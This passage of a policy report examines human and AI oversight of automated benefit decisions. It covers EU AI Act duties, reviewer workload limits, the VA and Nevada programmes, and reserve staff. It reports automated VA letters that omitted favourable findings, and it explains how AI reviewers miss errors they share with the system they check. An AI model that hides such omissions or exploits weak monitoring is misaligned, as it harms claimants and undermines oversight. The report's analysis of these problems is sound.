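For other systems, a regulator could argue that the Act implies a requirement for enough overseers. Someone who has to approve 500 cases an hour has about seven seconds for each and can hardly oversee the system effectively. This seems a good reading of the law, since competence and authority are of little use without time. But a regulator would have to prove that the workload had made oversight ineffective in a particular case, which is harder than checking the number of overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats what counts as effective oversight as an open question.

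Providers could also set the limit themselves. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so deployers would have to respect any maximum number of cases per overseer specified there. This is an inference from the text. However, providers have little commercial reason to set such a limit, since it would make their products more expensive to use.

Adding a person to the process doesn't exempt a system from these duties. Human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A person also doesn't have to intervene in every decision. The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, considers such intervention impossible or undesirable in many cases, and calls for more checking and stricter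 governance where people can oversee less.

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding on public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

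Other systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A benefits agency with an older system may therefore have until 2030 to arrange human oversight of it, though data protection law and national rules on automated decisions still apply.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A standard covering human oversight was still in preparation. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Either the oversight standard or the guidelines could explain how a deployer should calculate how many overseers it needs.

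### A maximum load for each reviewer

An Australian framework for AI agents contains the kind of limit that the AI Act lacks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote the framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for Australia's industry department. It recommends that an organisation define the most review work each person can sustain in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

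To detect when reviewers are overloaded, the organisation would track how long requests have been waiting for approval, the number of approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each request. It would also track how often reviewers override the agent, how often requests reach a person, and what share of planted errors reviewers catch. The last measure matters most if reviewers have started to approve everything, because the queue will then show no sign of overload.

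Suppose four reviewers each have six hours a day for approvals, or 1,440 minutes between them. Agents send 300 low-risk requests that take two minutes each and 40 high-risk ones that take 15 minutes. The total is 1,200 minutes, and utilisation is 83%. If the number of requests doubles, the reviewers need 2,400 minutes a day. The organisation could respond in any of three ways:

| Response | Minutes of review per day | Reviewers | Utilisation |
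|---|---|---|---|
| Slow all the agents to half speed | 1,200 | 4 | 83% |
| Pause the agents that send low-risk requests | 1,200 | 4 | 83% |
| Add reviewers | 2,400 | 8 | 83% |

Like a benefits agency, an organisation would normally need to slow or pause its AI agents before hiring more reviewers. The separate limits for each level of risk are useful because they stop hundreds of easy approvals from using up the time reviewers need for difficult ones.

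Choosing the limit is harder than applying it, because Reid and colleagues don't propose a number and Turan leaves measuring how real reviewers tire to future work. An organisation could find its own limit by gradually raising the load until reviewers begin to miss planted errors. Do Nascimento suggests a 30-day trial before launch, using old cases or running the AI alongside the existing process, to measure how many cases reach reviewers and how long those cases wait.

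An AI system's accuracy is also a poor guide to the number of reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. With 10,000 cases and ten minutes per review, the first would need 160 more hours of review. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

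Evidence that load limits work in practice is missing. The Australian framework recommends them but gives no results from an organisation that has tried one, and the department that funded the framework has not committed to following it. Many organisations do keep people closely involved. In a survey of 86 deployed systems, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These figures don't show how much work each person had.

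Governments have collected little evidence of their own. Do Nascimento cites a 2026 OECD report in which 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government. Only ten reported measuring the effects of particular uses, and only eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI.

### AI in veterans' claims

Instead of limiting the work, agencies can let AI do some of it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automated tools to fetch medical records, organise evidence and route disability claims. In GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, credits such tools with helping the department complete a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025. The average time to complete a claim had fallen 42% to 81 days. Devlin told Congress that people make the decisions and that automation will not deny a claim.

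VA also reports an accuracy rate of 93.95%, its highest in two years. This rate counts individual issues, such as a knee injury or hearing loss, and one claim can cover several. If errors were independent, about 27% of claims with five issues would contain at least one mistake. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. The rate also doesn't compare claims processed with and without the tools, so it can't show how much the tools improved accuracy.

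FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, a later account of the programme, reports that VA's inspector general found about 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. A favourable finding is a point VA has already accepted, such as a veteran's wartime service. A claimant who doesn't know that VA has accepted a point may waste months proving it again on appeal. The omissions also show how one fault can affect thousands of people.

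At a House subcommittee hearing covered by FedScoop, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that cuts affecting 2,700 claims examiners had made it harder to keep people involved. She also said that incorrect output from the tools had left some examiners feeling like unpaid software testers. As a member of the opposition party, she had a political interest in the criticism, but the concern is easy to quantify. VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims in the roughly 25 weeks to 22 March 2026, or about 57,000 a week. If examiners spent ten more minutes on each claim, the extra work would occupy around 320 people.

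### AI in Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has gone further by using AI to help decide unemployment benefit appeals. Claimants were waiting an average of 432 days for a hearing by early 2024, according to *Nevada Faces Automated Benefits Risk in AI Jobless Appeals*, an article by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. The state's employment department then worked with Google on a system that looks up earlier rulings and laws and drafts a decision for a human referee to review.

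Officials said a manual ruling takes three hours and an AI draft takes five minutes, but the five minutes don't include the referee's time checking the draft. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argued that proper scrutiny would use up much of the time saved. The contract set an accuracy target of 90%.

Shah's point depends on how long scrutiny takes. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and a referee has 30 hours a week. The catch rates below are guesses:

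| Time checking each draft | Decisions per week | Wrong drafts the referee catches | Wrong decisions issued per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 360 | 20% | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 60% | 4 |
| 90 minutes | 20 | 90% | 1 |

A referee who writes every ruling by hand completes ten a week. Even spending 90 minutes checking each ruling instead would double that output, though this is far less than the 36-fold gain from cutting three hours to five minutes. With up to 12,000 appeals pending in early 2024, careful checking would take about 13 years of staff time, compared with 26 for writing the rulings by hand. The state should also measure how often its manual rulings are wrong, since a 10% error rate might be an improvement.

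### The case for relying on AI reviewers

Someone who has waited 432 days for a hearing might reasonably prefer a quick answer from a machine to a slow one from a person. Human reviewers also disagree with one another, get tired and tend to trust computers too much. An AI reviewer can read a long file in minutes and apply the same standard throughout the week.

The models are also improving quickly. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The estimate was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of which were in software and had answers a computer can check. A four-hour review of a benefit file is well within that length, so the difficulty of the task may no longer be the main obstacle.

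Errors in benefit reviews can be harder to detect than errors in software, where a failed test reveals the mistake at once. A wrongly refused appeal may look just like a correctly refused one. Reid and colleagues argue that AI agents struggle most in fields without quick verification, such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the answer. METR has found progress on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap between these fields and software may be narrowing. An agency can test how well an AI handles benefit reviews by giving it several thousand closed cases for which experienced reviewers have established the correct results.

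The safest large-scale use of AI is probably to search for errors that nobody has challenged. Checking 100,000 old refusals by hand at four hours each would take 286 years of staff time. AI could read all of them and pass the 3,000 most doubtful to staff, and checking those would take less than nine years of staff time. If the AI missed an error, the person who was refused would be no worse off. The agency would still need to check a random sample of the remaining refusals to estimate how many errors the AI had missed.

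An agency could also let AI accept challenges but not reject them. People with clear cases would get their money quickly, and reviewers would have more time for the rest. The AI would accept some challenges wrongly, so the agency would have to check a sample of those it accepted.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

An agency that treats agreement between two AI models as confirmation will sometimes confirm an error, because both models can make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

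The problem may be worse in appeals. If a refusal can only be upheld or overturned, two systems that both get a case wrong will always give the same answer. The number of errors that survive review therefore depends on how often the second model fails on the cases that the first got wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. If the AI reviewer errs in 5% of cases and its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it will miss 25 of the 500. If it fails on half of the cases that the first system got wrong, it will miss 250, even though its overall accuracy could be almost as good as in the first scenario.

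Using models from different companies should reduce this overlap, but it won't help if both models work from the same bad information. A South African applicant whose bank record shows a loan as income would probably lose whichever model reviewed the case, as would an Australian whose file contains only averaged earnings. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to ask the person for new evidence, or send the case to somebody who can.

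The agency can fairly easily measure how much the two systems' errors overlap by giving the AI reviewer cases that the first system is known to have decided wrongly, without showing it the first result. If the reviewer catches 90% of planted errors but only 50% of these real ones, the planted errors were too easy or the two systems share a weakness.

### Keeping people in reserve

An agency that relies on AI reviewers still needs people if it has to switch the AI off. Under the lower Robodebt forecast, 53 reviewers could handle 15,660 reviews a year at four hours each. Suppose AI assistance cuts this to one hour, so the agency needs only 14 people. Then it discovers a fault in the AI and works without it for three months:

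| Reviewers | Backlog after three months without AI | Time to clear it once the AI returns |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | About 2,700 | About eight months |
| 25 | About 1,700 | About one month |

The 11 additional people would cost around $1.1 million a year at $100,000 each, and the agency would still employ fewer than half of the original 53. The agency would probably also need to recheck decisions the faulty AI had influenced, which would make the reserve more valuable. An agency with a second, independent AI system could manage with a smaller reserve if the fault didn't affect both.

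Reserve staff need regular casework to keep their skills. Reid and colleagues recommend setting aside a share of decisions for people to make. In this example, the 25 reviewers could decide 30% of the reviews entirely by hand and still keep utilisation at 85%. If the agency chose those cases at random, it could compare the results with the AI-assisted ones. If the two groups were equally accurate year after year, the agency would have good grounds for a smaller reserve.
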